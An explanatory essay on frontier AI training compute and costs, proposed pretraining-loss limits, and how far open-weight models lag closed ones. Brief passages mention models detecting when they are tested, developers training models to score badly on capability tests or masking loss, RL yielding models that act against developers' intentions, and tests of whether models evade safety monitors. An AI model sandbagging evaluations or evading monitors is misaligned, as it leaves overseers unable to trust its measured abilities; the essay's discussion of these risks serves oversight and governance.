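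In the same thread, Vladimir_Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require. If Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and the methods discovered since are three times as efficient, a secret project would still need 10^26 FLOP to match it. Both the training compute and the efficiency gain are guesses, and the efficiency gain will keep growing.

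### Limits on loss

A limit on pretraining loss would avoid part of this problem, because better algorithms and data lower the loss even when compute stays the same. Pachocki suggested that laboratories agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example of a milestone was a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or programs read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

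He expects further transformative capabilities, without naming them, at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's code. He also expects today's safety checks to work less well at that level, partly because models will more often detect that they are being tested. If loss keeps falling at the rate METR estimated for 2026, a laboratory's loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months, leaving little time to agree on anything.

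Mowshowitz reports that METR's Ajeya Cotra welcomed the idea and called perplexity "a natural metric to track and create limits around". Kaplan was more doubtful. He values loss as a research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The most serious is that loss doesn't reflect the effects of RL. Faisal gives the figures Kaplan used, with capability scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

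| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but not the more capable o3. Similarly, three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. In Kaplan's words, loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A limit on loss would therefore miss capable models, as compute thresholds do, though for a different reason.

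Kaplan's other objections concern how companies would respond. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, a developer could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as strong, with almost no downside. For instance, it could leave certain kinds of code out of pretraining and add them later. A limit on pretraining alone would also push companies towards heavier RL, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of RL environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

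Differences between tokenizers are easier to deal with. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its models' loss per token and would make them seem closer to any limit. Dividing the total loss on a passage by its number of characters instead of tokens removes this distortion. Laboratories would still need a shared test text that none of them had trained on, and someone independent to keep it secret.

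A harder problem is that researchers would keep finding better methods while everyone waits at the limit, as Lorica notes in summarising Kaplan's post. The first model trained after the pause could therefore be a large jump in capability. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, concluded that any agreement has to slow AI research itself and not just the training of capable models. He preferred caps on compute.

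Kaplan would replace the single limit with three measurements: a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent auditors inside the laboratories would check the numbers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing related figures, including the share of AI research that AI performs and how a company divides its compute. Dario Amodei has proposed that laboratories wait a set number of days after training a model that advances the frontier before they use it for AI research.

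Capability scores track what people fear more closely than loss or compute does, but they exist only after training, when the laboratory already has the model. A laboratory can calculate the compute of a planned run and forecast its loss from smaller models, so a limit on either can stop the run before it begins. Companies could also train a model to score badly on capability tests, much as they could worsen its loss, which is one reason auditors would need access to the training as well as the results.

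## What training costs and who can pay for it

If compute drives much of the progress at the frontier, its price partly determines who can work there. Leading laboratories rarely publish training costs, but outsiders can estimate the cost of a run from the compute it used.

### The price of a single run

The cost of renting the chips for a training run is

cost = C / (chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour.

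C is the training compute in FLOP. Chip speed is the most operations a chip can do in a second, and utilisation is the share of that speed it reaches in practice. Dividing by 3,600 turns seconds into hours.

An Nvidia H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second in the number format that developers commonly use for training. Chips spend part of a large run waiting for data from memory or from other chips, so a utilisation of 40% is a fair assumption. That leaves 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. For a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the calculation goes like this:

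1. 5 × 10^26 FLOP at 4 × 10^14 a second takes 1.25 × 10^12 chip-seconds.
2. That is 347 million chip-hours.
3. At $2 an hour, the bill is $694 million.

The developer would need about 145,000 chips to finish in 100 days. The cost depends on the assumed utilisation and price per chip-hour. The same run would cost $926 million at 30% utilisation, or $1.04 billion at $3 per chip-hour.

With the original assumptions, one dollar buys 7.2 × 10^17 FLOP, which makes it easy to price other runs.

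| Run | Training compute (FLOP) | Rental cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 | $0.4 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | $4.6 million |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | $29 million |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | below 10^26 | below $140 million |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | $694 million |
| One guess at Anthropic's next large run | 1.5 × 10^27 | $2.1 billion |

The table shows what it would cost to repeat each run on rented H100s. The original developers of the older models paid more because they used older chips. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites an estimate of at least $4.6 million for GPT-3's cloud computing in 2020, more than ten times the figure in the table.

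### Buying chips, paying staff and running experiments

Large developers often own their chips or have private deals for them, so public rental prices overstate what a run costs them. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, instead charged each run for the value its chips lost while it lasted. Chips lose value mainly because better ones come out. The paper assumes a loss of about 28% a year, which gives

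cost of the run ≈ value of one chip × (chip-hours / 8,760) × 0.32.

Chips lose value at a continuous rate of 32% a year. If a new chip costs $40,000, including its share of the servers and networking, dividing the yearly loss at that rate by 8,760 hours gives about $1.46 per chip-hour. The run of 347 million chip-hours therefore uses up about $510 million of chip value. Electricity adds about $40 million if each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts and power costs 8 cents a kilowatt-hour.

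Buying the 145,000 chips, however, would cost $5.8 billion. The developer can reuse them after the run but must find the money or credit before it starts. Estimates of GPT-4's training cost also vary widely depending on which expenses they include.

| What the figure for GPT-4 covers | Cost |
|---|---|
| Chip value lost and electricity used in the final run | $40 million |
| Chip value lost over the whole development, including experiments | $90 million |
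| Purchase of the hardware | $800 million |

Pilz and colleagues also cite a press report that GPT-4 cost up to $100 million to train. This need not conflict with the $40 million estimate, since the two figures may not cover the same work.

Cottier and colleagues estimate that pay and company shares for research staff made up 29% to 49% of the development costs of GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B. Computing hardware made up 47% to 64%, and energy only 2% to 6%. The staff figures are rough because they rely on lists of contributors, 25 for GPT-3 and 284 for GPT-4, and on guesses about how much of their time those people gave. The totals leave out data-centre buildings and the purchase of training data.

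The paper also assumes that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run, including experiments and failed attempts. That range now looks low for a whole company. Denain and Wu found that final runs took only 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. If the $694 million run were a tenth of its developer's spending on such compute, the total would be about $7 billion. Part of the difference arises because a company's total includes research that never leads to a released model.

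For the ten most compute-intensive models at any given time, the cost of the final training run, counting chip depreciation and energy, grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016 (90% interval 2.0 to 2.9). Estimates based on rental prices grew at nearly the same rate but were twice as high for a typical run. If the trend continues from GPT-4, a run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027.

Some models from 2025 and 2026 cost more than the trend implies, and others cost less. The trend gives about $300 million for July 2025, when Grok 4 came out, but I calculate that its chips and power cost $550 million.

 

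Most of the Claude models released in 2026 would cost less than $140 million each to train at $2 an hour, when the trend was approaching $1 billion. The trend covers only the largest runs, so these models don't refute it, but they show that a developer can reach the frontier with a final run that costs far less.

### DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million

The best-known low training cost is for DeepSeek-V3, the base of the reasoning model R1. DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report puts training at 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, a version of the H100 made for export to China. At an assumed $2 an hour, that comes to $5.576 million.

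DeepSeek's reported training cost is believable. The formula gives $4.6 million for pretraining alone, and slightly lower utilisation would account for the rest. The technical report says plainly that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on the network design, the algorithms and the data, but many readers took it for the cost of creating the model. The figure also leaves out salaries and the purchase of the 2,048 chips DeepSeek used, which would cost about $80 million at $40,000 each.

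DeepSeek has not published its spending on experiments. If V3's final training run took the same share of research and development compute spending as final runs did at Z.ai and MiniMax (12% and 23%), the total would be $25 million to $45 million, which is still cheap. The fair comparison for the $5.6 million cost of V3's final run is the $29 million that GPT-4's final run would cost at the same hourly price, not the billions that OpenAI spends in a year.

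### Commitments of $900 billion

Anthropic, a leading developer, listed $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, in a November 10, 2026 amendment to its stock-market listing filings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, and the company expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030.

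Much of the computing covered by the headline number will serve customers rather than train models, and the amount is not fixed. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that a week earlier, when the total was $895.4 billion, $213.8 billion of it was subject to conditions or termination rights. That total excluded an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

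The $70.7 billion due within a year would pay for about 100 training runs the size of Grok 4's. It slightly exceeds Anthropic's annual revenue at the third-quarter rate, about $68 billion. Any one training run is a small part of what a developer on this scale has to pay for, so the developer needs paying customers or very patient investors.

### Who trains large models

Training a notable model used to be cheap. In 2012, three researchers at the University of Toronto built AlexNet with two consumer graphics cards. Its training would now cost about 70 cents on an H100 at $2 an hour. Universities produced most of the notable machine-learning models until 2014, according to Stanford University's *AI Index*, an annual survey of the field. In its 2025 edition, companies account for nearly 90% of the notable models of 2024, up from 60% in 2023. Institutions in the United States produced 40 of the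 2024 models, those in China 15 and those in Europe three.

Even fewer organizations have models at the top of the field. In Epoch AI's data on open and closed models, which include releases up to May 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta each have a model that scores at least 155 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Moonshot, a Chinese company, has one that scores 152. Universities hardly appear, though Tsinghua University shares credit with Z.ai for GLM-4.6, which scores 141.

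Besiroglu and others, cited by Pilz and colleagues, call the widening gap between companies and universities a "compute divide". Academics can still do some pretraining. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed academic researchers about their computing resources and measured how long it would take to reproduce published models with those resources. Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, originally took three days to train on 64 GPUs. With better settings, four GPUs could train it in 18 days.

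Training Pythia-1B took about 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP, or 1/280,000 of the compute used for Grok 4. This gap limits what outsiders can learn about scale. The largest runs in the experiment with old and new datasets used 10^19 FLOP, which costs about $14 on rented H100s, so a university can afford hundreds of them. Testing whether the result holds at 10^25 FLOP would cost about $14 million per run.

Governments have tried to fill some of the gap. In January 2024, the US National Science Foundation began a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which offers researchers computing time from public agencies and companies. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer has 5,448 Nvidia chips about as fast as the H100, and Germany's JUPITER has about 24,000. The training times below assume that one project has the whole machine and that each chip delivers 4 × 10^14 operations a second.

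| Machine | A run the size of DeepSeek-V3's | A run the size of Grok 4's |
|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | 18 days | 7 years |
| JUPITER | 4 days | 20 months |

Many projects share public computing systems, so no research group gets one to itself for long. These systems can support serious research on models that were near the frontier a few years ago, but they cannot reproduce the largest commercial training runs.

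### Two effects of falling costs

The cost of reaching any fixed level of performance keeps falling because chips get cheaper and methods improve. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Small developers may still not catch up because, as Pilz and colleagues point out, the same improvements also help the largest ones. More people can reach a given performance, which they call the access effect, and everyone can get more from a given budget, which they call the performance effect.

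Suppose that chips and methods together make training four times cheaper each year, and that a new capability first costs $500 million.

| Years later | Cost of that capability | What $500 million then buys, at the original prices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 million | $500 million of training |
| 1 | $125 million | $2 billion |
| 2 | $31 million | $8 billion |
| 3 | $8 million | $32 billion |
| 4 | $2 million | $128 billion |

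After four years, a small company can afford the capability, but a developer that still spends $500 million can train a model that would have cost $128 billion at the start. Both can do more than before, and the bigger spender is still ahead. New capabilities, including dangerous ones such as skill at cyberattacks, therefore tend to appear first in the biggest spenders' models and later in those of other developers.

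The leading developers have raised their spending fastest and stopped publishing many of their methods, and some design their own chips. These changes widen the gap between them and everyone else, but this simple picture leaves them out because it assumes that each developer's budget stays constant and that everyone has the same methods. Others can narrow the gap without paying for their own training run by renting access to a leading model, downloading one whose parameters are public, or stealing one.

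The gap also closes where performance can't improve much further. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a bigger one adds little. The reverse holds in contests such as financial trading or lawsuits, where the side with a slightly better model can win most of the rewards.

### Will small budgets catch up?

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) that diminishing returns limit the whole field. They compare two developers that both start by spending $1,000 on each model. The "meek" developer keeps that budget, while the leader multiplies its spending by about 3.6 every year. Both benefit equally as chips become 1.4 times as cost-effective and methods 2.8 times as efficient each year.

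Loss follows a version of the Chinchilla law,

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7,

where C is effective compute. At 10^17 FLOP per dollar, the first $1,000 buys 10^20 FLOP and leaves a reducible loss of 0.85. After t years the difference between the two developers is

gap = 0.85 × [3.92^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t)].

The meek developer's effective compute grows 3.92-fold a year, which is 1.4 × 2.8, and the leader's grows 14-fold, because its budget grows too.

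| Years | Leader's budget | Meek reducible loss | Leader's reducible loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,600 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| 3 | $45,000 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 15 | $195 billion | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.03 |

The gap peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks, however much the leader spends. The leader soon has almost no reducible loss left to remove, while the meek developer still has plenty. With the flatter 2020 scaling law, the peak comes after about ten years.

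The arithmetic is right that the two developers converge in loss, but the conclusion depends on whether the difference in loss is what matters. After ten years the meek developer's reducible loss is about seven times the leader's, and that ratio keeps growing. On the scale behind the ECI, capability rises with the logarithm of compute, so a leader whose budget grows 3.6-fold a year adds 0.21 units to its lead every year without limit. That is nearly 40% of the frontier's usual yearly progress.

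Gundlach and colleagues offer several reasons to trust the first measure. On a benchmark such as MMLU, scores follow an S-curve in loss, so the gap in scores opens and later closes. It takes longer to close when a task needs several right answers in a row. They also calculate how much text an ideal observer would need to tell with 95% confidence which model is better. This observer sees the probabilities both models give to each real token, and the number of tokens needed is about 2.65 divided by the gap in loss. By that formula, the observer needs 13 tokens when the gap in loss peaks and about 80 after 15 years, so the models become harder to tell apart, but a short paragraph is still enough.

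The paper also identifies where its model may fail. The model assumes that language models learn to predict a fixed body of human text, but RL and synthetic data can teach skills that such text does not contain. A tiny difference in average loss can accompany a large difference in arithmetic ability, and in competition a small advantage may decide who wins. Since recent progress has relied heavily on RL, these exceptions now cover much of what developers compete on.

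The paper's evidence from real models is mixed. Models that cost between 50 cents and $1 per million tokens to use converged on the best models available, but that result covers only the cost of using models that someone else paid to train. To compare training budgets, the paper had to use parameter counts as a rough substitute for compute, and there the gap seemed to be constant or growing.

### How far behind open-weight models are

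Open-weight models provide another test, because their developers mostly have less compute than the leading American laboratories. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared models by their scores on the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. For each open-weight model, he looked for the first closed model that had already reached the same score by the day the open model's parameters became public.

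| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 |

The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones has shown no clear trend since 2024, though it grows by a day every day until the next open release. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, but it was 93 days behind, with 337 points to 368 for Claude Fable 5.2. The true lag may be longer, because laboratories sometimes have stronger unreleased models.

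In *Prediction*, Dborin had looked at a similar chart of open models catching up and forecast that a frontier open model would come out on that same day. The three-month lag shows that extending such a trend line is unreliable.

The distance in points can change even faster. K3.1 Pro scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's separate Intelligence Index when Moonshot announced it in October, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). By early December it trailed the top closed models by 11 or 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The gap will therefore look unusually small if it is measured just after a big open release.

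Epoch AI estimates that open models have lagged closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), since January 2026. Another Epoch AI estimate is three months and 7 points. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post, used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions, which developers cannot train for directly. The gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1.

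Cybersecurity also shows a longer lag. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, bases that estimate on Z.ai's GLM-5.3. The British government's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in a joint British and American assessment in July 2026, while leading American models averaged 76.2%. The lag is roughly the time defenders have to prepare between the appearance of the first model with a dangerous skill and the release of one that anyone can download.

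The same lag in months means a larger gap in ability when progress is faster. If time horizons double every seven months, a model four months behind can handle tasks about two-thirds as long as the leader's. If they double every 3.6 months, as METR found in 2026, it can handle tasks less than half as long.

These results fit the account of Pilz and colleagues better than general convergence, because open models repeatedly catch up on a given benchmark while the leaders move on to a harder one. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, divides the history into eras with different benchmarks. In the GPT-3.5 era, Llama 2 began far behind, scoring 39.9 against 75.7, and open models closed that gap by July 2024. That December, DeepSeek-V3 scored 94.1, nearly matching GPT-4o's 95.5.

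Still, open models' lag behind closed ones is short given the difference in spending. 4o4-ai quotes Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, calling it "surprising" that closed models had not increased their lead despite having so much more compute. He adds that closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open ones with similar scores, which fits the longer lag on private benchmarks.

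Epoch AI's compute estimates show that catching up can be cheap. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 on the ECI in January 2026, about the same as Grok 4's 147.4 from July 2025. Training it took an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, or $8 million of rented computing, compared with $694 million for Grok 4. Grok 4 was inefficient for its size and its cost estimate is speculative, but the difference would still be large even if that estimate were five times too high.

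Moonshot is still not a meek developer in the 2025 paper's sense, because its models are getting bigger. K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Most individuals can't afford even to run it. At one byte per parameter, the model needs 3 terabytes of memory, or at least 38 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. Renting those would cost about $76 an hour. Most people will pay by use instead. At launch, Moonshot charged $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5.

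### Catching up by distillation

Distillation also saves a follower money, because someone else has paid to train the model it learns from. American companies and government agencies have accused Chinese developers of relying on distillation, and Anthropic and others strengthened their defences against it in 2026.

In the Chinese-language commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, 佘 (2026) writes that Chinese developers then released no major flagship for over two months, which many people took as a sign that the accusations were true. Moonshot denied copying existing models and credited K3's gains to its own work on the optimiser and network design. 佘 sees the release of K3.1 Pro after the defences had tightened as the clearest counterexample to the claim that Chinese models depend entirely on distillation.

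It is a counterexample to the strongest version of that claim, but it is weak evidence of how much distillation helped. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by further training K3, which came out in July, so its pretraining was complete before most of the quiet period. Moonshot could also have used any outputs it had collected earlier. Better evidence would come from a new base model trained entirely after the defences took effect, or from records of the training data, which Moonshot has not published.

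How long followers can stay close to the frontier depends partly on how they catch up. If they rely mainly on published methods and their own research, they could keep up or even take the lead. If they rely on distillation, better defences against it would lengthen their lag, and they would need someone else to keep paying to train frontier models. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, Lambert argues that the long-term outcome depends more on economics than on ability, because developers need real revenue from AI to justify further investment. Moonshot sells access to a model whose parameters it also gives away, so competitors can offer the same model without paying to train it.
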